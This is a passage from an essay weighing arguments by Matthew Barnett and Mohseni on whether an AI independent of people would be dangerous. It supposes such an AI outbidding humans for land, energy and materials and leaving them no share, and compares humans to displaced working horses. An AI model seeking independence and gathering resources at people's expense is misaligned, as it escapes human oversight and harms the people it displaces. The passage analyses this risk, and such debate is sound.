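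A third group of arguments is that AI may become independent but that this would not be dangerous. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, because it would not have to secure supplies from them or worry about them going on strike. Mohseni agrees that if such an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything people have, the partnership would end but people would be no worse off than before.

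The disagreement is therefore about whether an independent AI would want the same land, energy and materials as people. It could get them by outbidding people, without attacking anyone. Barnett's argument would hold if the AI had modest goals or plentiful resources elsewhere. But if it could always use more, independence would remove its reason to leave people a share.

Mohseni mentions working horses as a warning. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. But horses did not own the farms they worked on or control their own breeding. People still own nearly everything that AI agents run on, and a human supplier who loses a job to a machine can keep a house, a vote and shares in the company that made the machine.
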